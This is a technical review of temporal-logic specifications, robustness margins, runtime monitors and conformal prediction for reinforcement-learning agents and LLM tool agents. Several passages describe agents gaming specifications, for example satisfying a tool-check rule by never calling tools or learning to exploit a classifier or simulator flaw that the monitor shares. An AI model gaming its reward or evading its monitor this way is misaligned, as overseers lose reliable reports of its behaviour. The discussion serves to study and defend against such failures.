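Someone who can't write a formula may still be able to judge whether a run is acceptable. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a learner that asks for such judgements. It starts with ten labelled traces and lists every formula up to a certain size that is consistent with them. It then picks two of these formulas, finds a trace that satisfies only one of them, and asks the teacher whether that trace is acceptable. Either answer rules out at least one formula.

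In one example, a robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. The learner shows the teacher a run with two pickups followed by one delivery. The teacher rejects it, which rules out the formula that only requires a delivery at some point after each pickup.

Roy and Huang tested 36 target formulas, 16 of them in four simulated environments, using a program as the teacher. When the learner compared all the remaining candidates, it found a formula equivalent to the target in all 180 runs. Beyond the first ten traces, it needed an average of 6.2 questions when any sequence of events was possible and 2.5 in the environments, with as many as 5.1 million candidates.

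This method could reveal the gap in the delivery car's orders, since a car that drives through the depot without stopping satisfies $\Diamond\text{depot}$ but not $\Diamond(\text{depot} \wedge \text{stopped})$. This would work only if "stopped" is one of the labels, because the questions can only test distinctions that the labels can express.

The teacher can also give hints, such as "something required is missing". Wrong hints did no harm when the learner used them only to decide which candidates to compare first, but success fell to between 54 and 74 per cent when it used them to exclude candidates. The simulated teacher never mislabelled a trace, and the learner knew the size of the target formula to within one symbol. Roy and Huang leave human teachers and labelling mistakes to future work.

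Their most worrying result is that random tests missed most of the wrong formulas. A version of the learner that compared only three candidates at a time, and so made fewer queries, returned 135 wrong formulas in the environments. Testing each formula on 60 random runs exposed only 3 of them, and 300 runs exposed 21. The undetected formulas gave the wrong verdict on at most 0.2 per cent of random runs. The error rate could be higher for a trained agent, because training steers it towards whatever the formula rewards, which may be behaviour that the formula judges wrongly.

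A learned formula may also omit whatever the training environment already enforces. In a taxi simulation, "eventually drop off the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then drop them off" are equivalent, because a passenger must be in the taxi to be dropped off. Parac and colleagues describe the same effect in an office that a robot can reach only through the coffee room. Their program would learn a machine with no step for getting coffee. If someone later opens another door to the office, the robot can complete the learned task without the coffee.

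### Formulas and reward machines written by language models

A language model can write the specification from a description in English. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote the reward machine, the Python code that computes the labels, and an instruction for each state of the machine. A second model criticised each draft, and a person could approve or correct it.

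On three long puzzles with keys and locked doors, the agent with the generated machine earned close to the full reward, while the alternatives made no progress. In a game like Minecraft, the machine split "mine a diamond" into collecting wood, stone, iron and the diamond, and the agent consistently completed the whole sequence. Each result is an average over three training runs. The agents also received the environment's own reward for finishing, so the experiments show that the machines guided the search well, but they give less evidence about whether a generated machine could safely define the task by itself.

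Creus Castanver and colleagues also had smaller open models write specifications for 1,000 tasks. Larger models produced correct ones more often, as judged by another language model. Mistral-Small was better at the structure of the machine than at the labelling code, and a designer who checks only the machine would miss errors in that code. Creus Castanver and colleagues find the machines easy to interpret and modify, but the experts in the 2023 experiments were overconfident in this sort of judgement.

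*RESTL* (2025) trains a model to translate English into STL, with separate rewards for using the right basic statements, matching the original English when translated back, brevity, and similarity to a reference formula. All four rewards compare texts or formulas, so they would not detect that the English sentence itself left out stopping.

Delgrange proposes a loop in which a language model revises the specification during operation, for instance when a blocked corridor makes the old one impossible to satisfy. A verifier then checks plans against the new formula and returns counterexamples, but this can't show that the formula is still what the user wanted.

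### Temporal-logic feedback for language-model agents

Language-model agents that call software tools can also receive this feedback. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic has become the dominant language for specifying their behaviour. It gives two examples:

$$\Box(\neg\text{auth} \Rightarrow \neg\text{access}), \qquad \Box(\text{tool\_call} \Rightarrow \bigcirc\,\text{verify\_output}).$$

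The first formula forbids access to data without authentication, and the second requires a check immediately after every tool call. Labels such as "tool_call" come from a log, so they are far more reliable than labels from a camera. A label can still mean less than intended, because an agent might run the check and ignore its result. An agent can also satisfy the second formula by never calling a tool.

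*AgentLTL* (2026) evaluates such agents, constrains them while they run, and fine-tunes them, all using one specification language, a version of LTL that can refer to particular objects. Fine-tuning improved the accuracy of the answers and compliance with the required procedure. The gains carried over to task templates that the agents hadn't seen in training, which suggests that they learned something about procedure beyond the training templates, at least within the same benchmark. Most violations concerned the order of tool calls.

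The benchmark also revealed failures that a check of the final answer would miss, including agents that gave the right answer without evidence to support it, stopped too early, or looped unproductively. Measuring accuracy alongside compliance helps catch agents that comply by calling no tools, since they would probably get many answers wrong.

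## Does the training score measure robustness in operation?

Qian and Mitsch suggest reusing the training formula as a monitor in operation. This takes little extra work, because the designer already has the formula, the program that reads the signals and the rules for computing the margin.

The margin also gives earlier warning of danger than a true-or-false check. If the delivery car's speed climbs from 41 to 44, 47 and 49 km/h under a limit of 50, a true-or-false monitor reports compliance four times, while the margin falls from 9 to 6, 3 and 1. An operator or a program can then slow the car before it exceeds the limit. A designer who also records the margin of each part of the formula can see which requirement is at risk, and a temporal behaviour tree makes these margins easy to record.

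### What a positive margin guarantees

Suppose a finished trace has a margin of 1. The verdict stays the same if every quantity that the formula compares with zero changes by less than 1 at every step. This is because computing the margin only involves flipping signs and taking minimums and maximums, and when every number in a list moves by less than 1, the smallest and the largest also move by less than 1. For example, suppose a car must stay under 22 m/s and come within 5 metres of a depot. If it peaks at 21 m/s and gets within 3 metres, its margin is 1, and it would still comply if every speed were wrong by 0.9 m/s and every distance by 0.9 metres.

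*STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) describes the quantity underlying the margin as the amount of additive noise a signal can take before the verdict changes. According to *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016), the margin never overstates this amount. It can understate it, however. For example, every speed satisfies "drive below 20 or above 19", so no amount of noise can change the verdict, but the margin at 19.5 is only 0.5.

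These guarantees are simplest when the formula uses the measured signals directly. A formula about braking distance contains the term $v^2/2B$. At 20 m/s with braking of 3 m/s², a speed error of 1 m/s changes that term by 6.8 metres, which is more than a margin of 5 metres can cover. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) proves a version for random processes that accounts for this scaling. With probability 1, the margins of two processes differ by at most a constant times the largest gap between their signals over the period the formula depends on. The constant depends on the formula and its predicates.

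The ordinary margin doesn't measure tolerance of delay. Suppose the car must be within 5 metres of the depot from second 60 to second 70, and it stands exactly at the depot from second 59 to second 90. Its margin is 5 metres, but it could fail if it arrived two seconds later. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) uses a separate margin, measured in time steps, for shifts in timing.

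### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee compares one trace with another that differs from it by a known amount, but in operation nobody knows that amount. For example, if the speedometer reads too low, the monitor can't detect the error because it uses the same speedometer.

A wrong model causes a similar problem for the score that Qian and Mitsch derive from a proof. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 72 km/h, 60 metres before a 40 km/h sign, scored +2 for accelerating gently. That score is based on braking at 3 m/s². If a wet road cuts braking to 2 m/s², the car needs about 69 metres to slow to 40 km/h, so it can no longer do so before the sign, but the score is still +2.

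In unfamiliar conditions, a disturbance can push a trace much further off course than its initial effect suggests. A gust that moves a car by ten centimetres changes what the policy observes, and so how it steers next. A good policy corrects this error, but one trained without wind might amplify it until the deviation exceeds the margin. The wider gap to the speed limit that Qian and Mitsch observed in some of their agents is a larger margin on the test road, but they didn't measure how much disturbance it would absorb.

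A large margin at one step also does not guarantee that the agent will obey the constraint at later steps. A car 9 km/h below the limit at second 10 can be speeding at second 20.

### Margin intervals for unfinished traces

An operator wants a reading during the run, when the trace is still incomplete. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) replaces the single margin with an interval that covers every way the run could continue. The monitoring program uses measured values where they exist and the lowest and highest physically possible values elsewhere, then applies the usual minimum and maximum rules to both ends of the interval.

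Take the formula "speed always below 22 and distance eventually below 5". After two steps, the speeds are 18 and 21 and the distances 40 and 15. Speeds can only range from 0 to 30, so a future speed term $22 - v$ lies between −8 and 22. A future distance term $5 - d$ can be at most 5. The intervals are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{speed:}\quad & [\min(4, 1, -8),\ \min(4, 1, 22)] = [-8,\ 1]\\
\text{distance:}\quad & [\max(-35, -10),\ \max(-35, -10, 5)] = [-10,\ 5]\\
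\text{both:}\quad & [\min(-8, -10),\ \min(1, 5)] = [-10,\ 1]
\end{aligned}
$$

The lower end, −10, is the margin if the car never gets closer than 15 metres. The upper end, 1, is the best margin still possible, because the car has already driven at 21. The outcome is still open because zero lies between the two ends. The run has certainly failed if the upper end drops below zero, and certainly succeeded if the lower end rises above zero.

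Intervals can save computing time, because a program can stop a simulation as soon as the verdict is certain. Deshmukh and colleagues tested this on car-industry models and an automatic grading system for an online course, and saved 10 to 20 per cent of simulation time in most experiments. The monitoring added less than 1 per cent.

The interval is a conservative warning signal. A car that has never exceeded 5 m/s gets the same lower end for the speed part, −8, as one that has reached 21 m/s, because either might later reach 30 m/s. An "always" requirement therefore stays unconfirmed until its time window ends. Knowing how fast the car can accelerate would narrow the interval, but that again requires a model.

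The upper end can also be too high. Suppose a car on a 100-metre road must finish within 2 metres of both ends at once. The rules treat the two distances separately and give an upper end of +2, although the best possible margin is −48. The interval can therefore be wider than the exact one, although Deshmukh and colleagues state that their rules give the exact interval. It always contains the final margin, so a definite verdict is still correct, but the monitor may be late to detect that a run can no longer succeed.

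### Three numbers an operator could read

Besides the margin, an operator could read the learned satisfaction probability of the current state, or the graded model check on the action the agent has just chosen. They differ in what they require at the moment of use and in what makes them wrong:

| Reading | What the program needs | What makes it unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability | Current state and automaton state | New transition probabilities or a new policy |
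| Margin of the trace | The complete trace, or an interval until then | Faulty sensors |
| Model check | Current state and chosen action | Physics that differ from the model |

The program can compute the satisfaction probability without knowing the future because training has already averaged over possible futures. This probability is easy to interpret, but it becomes outdated fastest. If the agent learned a value of 0.85 on dry ground, the value will remain 0.85 after the ground ices over unless the agent keeps learning.

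The probability for a whole policy is even less useful during a run. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, point out that a system with a 99 per cent chance of being safe can still be in the middle of an unsafe run. The value for the current state changes during the run, but only in response to information in the state.

The model check also applies to the present, and the proof extends it to the future. The check doesn't depend on how often events occur, so more speed-limit signs wouldn't affect it, but weaker brakes would. ModelPlex can generate a second monitor that compares the car's motion with the model after each step. That monitor could reveal the weaker brakes, but only after the car had used them.

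The margin of a completed trace measures what happened, so it remains valid when the environment changes but doesn't predict future behavior. Forecasting the margin requires a predictor, and the operator then has to know how far to trust its predictions.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to bound its next error. Suppose a neural network predicts the rest of a run, and a program computes the margin of the predicted trace. For each of 200 recorded runs not used to train the network, the program subtracts the true margin from the predicted one, then sorts the 200 differences. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its difference is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 201, so it exceeds the 191st smallest of the original 200 with at most 5 per cent probability. If that 191st difference is 0.8 and the predicted margin is 1.2, the true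 margin is at least 0.4 with 95 per cent probability. This holds for any predictor and any distribution, but a poor predictor makes the bound loose.

Lindemann and colleagues tested this on a simulated F-16 fighter that had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They used 5,680 runs for calibration and aimed to keep the error within the bound 95 per cent of the time. On 100 new runs, the error stayed within the bound 96 times, and every run that the monitor cleared complied. In a driving simulator with 200 calibration runs, the monitor wrongly cleared one run in 100 for one lane-keeping controller and none for another.

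The 95 per cent is an average over all runs, including those that the monitor doesn't clear. If the monitor clears only 10 runs in 100, up to 5 of those 10 could be violations at a 5 per cent error rate. An operator who cares about the cleared runs should count the failures among them separately.

A change in the distribution weakens the guarantee. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) shows how to repair it if the operator knows a limit $\epsilon$ on the change. One measure of change is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions assign to any event. With a change of $\epsilon$ by this measure, a guarantee of $1-\delta$ can fall to $1-\delta-\epsilon$. To compensate, the program uses a higher place in the ranking, roughly the 85th percentile instead of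 the 80th when $\delta = 0.2$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$. Once $\epsilon$ reaches $\delta$, no finite bound is large enough, so a monitor that allows 5 per cent failures can't be repaired this way after a shift of 5 percentage points.

In one test, Zhao and colleagues increased the random noise on an aircraft's altitude from a standard deviation of 3 to 3.5 feet. They estimated the shift at 0.142, and only the corrected method reached the intended 80 per cent. In another, they moved a robot arm's box pick-up area by one centimetre in each direction and estimated a shift of 0.051. Both estimates required hundreds of runs under the new conditions. An operator facing unfamiliar weather won't have such runs and would have to guess $\epsilon$.

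*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of deployment runs to estimate how typical each calibration run is of the new conditions, and weights each calibration run accordingly. The method is for STL formulas learned from data, but it has the same limitation of needing some deployment runs first.

### A conformal shield for an F-16 engine

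In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) apply these ideas in the control loop of a learned policy. The policy sets the throttle of a simulated F-16 to hold a target airspeed, normally 500 feet per second. The simulation tracks only airspeed and engine power, and keeps all other variables fixed at their values for straight and level flight. Each run lasts 60 seconds, and the policy makes a decision every tenth of a second.

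With $e_t$ for the relative speed error, the basic requirement is

$$\Box_{[50,60]}\big(|e_t| \le 0.05\big),$$

so the speed must stay within 5 per cent of the target for the last ten seconds. Beirami and Islam didn't use the formula's margin as a reward. They trained the policy with PPO on

$$r_t = -|e_t| - \alpha\,(\Delta a_t)^2 + \beta\,\mathbf{1}\big[|e_t| \le 0.05\big],$$

where $\Delta a_t$ is the change in throttle and the last term is a bonus for being within 5 per cent. The training reward therefore already contained the formula's basic statement with the same tolerance, though without its time window.

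Beirami and Islam compared three ways of running the trained policy. The first applies its throttle commands unchanged. The second, which they call a rule-based STL shield, limits how fast the throttle can move but does not use the STL formula. The third, the conformal shield, has the same limit and also predicts the next airspeed with a linear equation. It adds an error bound calibrated on normal runs, repeats the prediction to cover six steps ahead, and computes the worst margin for each possible throttle setting.

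Their description of the next step is ambiguous. In the text, the shield applies the "most permissive" throttle that keeps the worst margin positive, or the setting with the largest margin if no throttle does. The printed equation always picks the setting with the largest margin, whatever the policy proposed. If the program follows the equation, the shield is a second controller, and its results provide little information about the learned policy.

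Under normal conditions, all three versions satisfied the formula. When the target dropped from 500 to 450 feet per second, the policy alone settled in 2.3 seconds, the version with the rate limit in 4.7 and the conformal version in 6.3. All three ended about 1.45 feet per second from the target.

Beirami and Islam then made the conditions harder in stages, without retraining. They ran each version 20 times per stage. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that satisfied the formula, followed by the average margin:

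| Conditions | Tolerance and window | Policy alone | Rate limit | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5%, 10 s | 100 / 0.044 | 100 / 0.044 | 100 / 0.044 |
| Small rate limit, slight sensor noise | 4%, 8 s | 100 / 0.030 | 100 / 0.032 | 100 / 0.032 |
| Throttle saturation, more delay or noise | 3%, 6 s | 90 / 0.016 | 95 / 0.021 | 100 / 0.020 |
| Different aerodynamic model, throttle cap, stronger noise and delay, sudden change of target | 2%, 5 s | 60 / 0.006 | 75 / 0.017 | 95 / 0.017 |

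In the hardest stage, the conformal shield succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, the rate limit in 15 and the policy alone in 12. Chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between the shield and the policy alone only about 2 per cent of the time. For the shield and the rate limit, the figure is about 18 per cent, so the evidence of a real difference is weaker.

The requirement became stricter along with the disturbances, so the fall from 100 to 60 per cent doesn't measure the effect of the disturbances alone. An average margin of 0.006 with a tolerance of 2 per cent means the policy's worst error in the final window averaged 1.4 per cent. Many of the failed runs may have stayed within the original tolerance of 5 per cent.

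The failure rate and average margin in the last row can't both be right. With a tolerance of 2 per cent, no run can have a margin above 0.02. If 5 runs in 20 failed, the average margin can be at most 0.015, but the table gives 0.017. Beirami and Islam are right that two controllers with similar average margins can have different satisfaction rates, but their figures for the rate limit illustrate this poorly.

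The experiment doesn't support their further conclusion that the shield provides a strong probabilistic guarantee under distribution shift. They set $\delta$ to 0.30, so each one-step prediction may miss its bound 30 per cent of the time. If the errors were independent, six in a row would all stay within the bound only about 12 per cent of the time, and the final window contains at least 50 steps. They calibrated the bound on normal runs of the unshielded policy, so both the disturbances and the shield's interventions change the distribution. They mention that one can enlarge the bound to allow for this, but they don't limit the shift or say how much to enlarge the bound. The 95 per cent is a promising test result for these particular disturbances, but its value doesn't depend on the shield's statistical theory.

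### Testing on the training score

A high score may be weaker evidence that a policy is safe once training has selected the policy for that score. Training favours any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that scores well only because the program computes the score wrongly. If the car has learned to run red lights in low sun because its classifier reads them as green, a monitor with the same classifier will record no violations. The classifier's error rate in ordinary driving no longer applies, because it may miss every violation that remains.

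Agents can exploit a flawed simulator in a similar way. *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) trained driving policies in learned models of a car's motion. It suggests, as a possible explanation of its results, that very expressive models may let a policy exploit subtle modelling errors, which makes the policy less robust elsewhere.

The argument for keeping the score is that the margin on a new run is a measurement. If an accurate speedometer shows that the car stayed 4 km/h below the limit, then it did, whatever reward it was trained on. Training is meant to raise compliance, so a high margin afterwards is the intended result. Replacing the formula only to make the monitor independent of training would mean monitoring something other than the requirement.

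The two arguments are right about different errors. The measurement argument holds for the part of the requirement that the formula captures and the sensors measure accurately. It doesn't help with a missing requirement or a systematic sensor error, because the monitor contains the same mistake the agent learned from. Learned satisfaction probabilities can also be too high even if the formula and sensors are perfect, because Q-learning uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be an overestimate. Running the finished policy and counting successes removes that error, but a count based on the same faulty labels would still be wrong.

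### Checks that add independent evidence

A designer can keep some formulas out of training and use them only for evaluation. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues did this with a simulated motorway driver. Formulas spanning at most 10 steps determined the reward. One, for example, detected when the car had followed another too closely for 10 steps. The researchers reserved formulas spanning 100 steps for evaluation, including one that required the car to drive fast for 15 consecutive steps at some point. They tested the agent on 100 episodes after every 100,000 training steps.

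The two sets share a speed threshold and lane position, so an error in either would affect both. A held-out formula is more informative if it uses a different sensor or covers something the training formula leaves out. For the delivery car, it could require the loading bay's scale to register the parcel. The held-out formula also has to stay out of training, which it doesn't if a designer adjusts the reward until the agent satisfies it.

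Injected disturbances test whether a margin seen in normal conditions holds in abnormal ones. *Learning When to Act* (2026) changed the mass of simulated machines by up to 30 per cent and added constant, periodic and sudden disturbances, without adjusting the safety filter's thresholds. Every episode under these disturbances finished safely, but the filter intervened more often as the disturbances grew. When the cart-pole's mass was 30 per cent too low, the filter's activation rate reached 13.9 per cent. Training on masses that varied by up to 40 per cent removed this sensitivity with almost no loss of normal performance.

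The disturbances in the test should differ from those in training. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests simulated walking robots under disturbances absent from training: noise in the robot's observations, random replacement of its actions, and changes to the environment. It measures the average return, but a designer could instead count how often the agent satisfies the formula.

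Random disturbances may miss the dangerous combinations, so Zhang and colleagues search for the smallest change that makes a controller fail. An outer search tries changes to the machine, such as stronger steering, and an inner search looks for the worst run under each change. They limited the search to 100 changes, with 100 simulations of each. For the racing car that has to stay between two boundaries, the smallest change they found that caused a failure was at a distance of 0.156 from normal on a normalised scale.

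The same car shows that the margin can be a poor measure of tolerance. At a distance of 0.190 in one direction and 0.184 in another, the worst margins the search found were 0.130 and 0.125, both still positive. These margins gave almost no indication of which direction was more dangerous, and the car can seem safe after a larger change in one direction but fail after a smaller change in another. The shapes of the worst runs were more informative. The worst run in the first direction resembled the normal run less (a similarity of 0.900, against 0.995 in the second), so Zhang and colleagues would search there first. With this comparison as a guide, their program found smaller changes that caused failure on four of six machines, though a search can still miss failures that exist.

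After deployment, an operator can compare the estimated satisfaction probability with outcomes. If the estimates average 0.95 at the start of 200 trips but only 170 trips comply, they are too high and need updating. The operator should take the outcomes from a source that doesn't share the monitor's sensors, such as the depot's delivery records.
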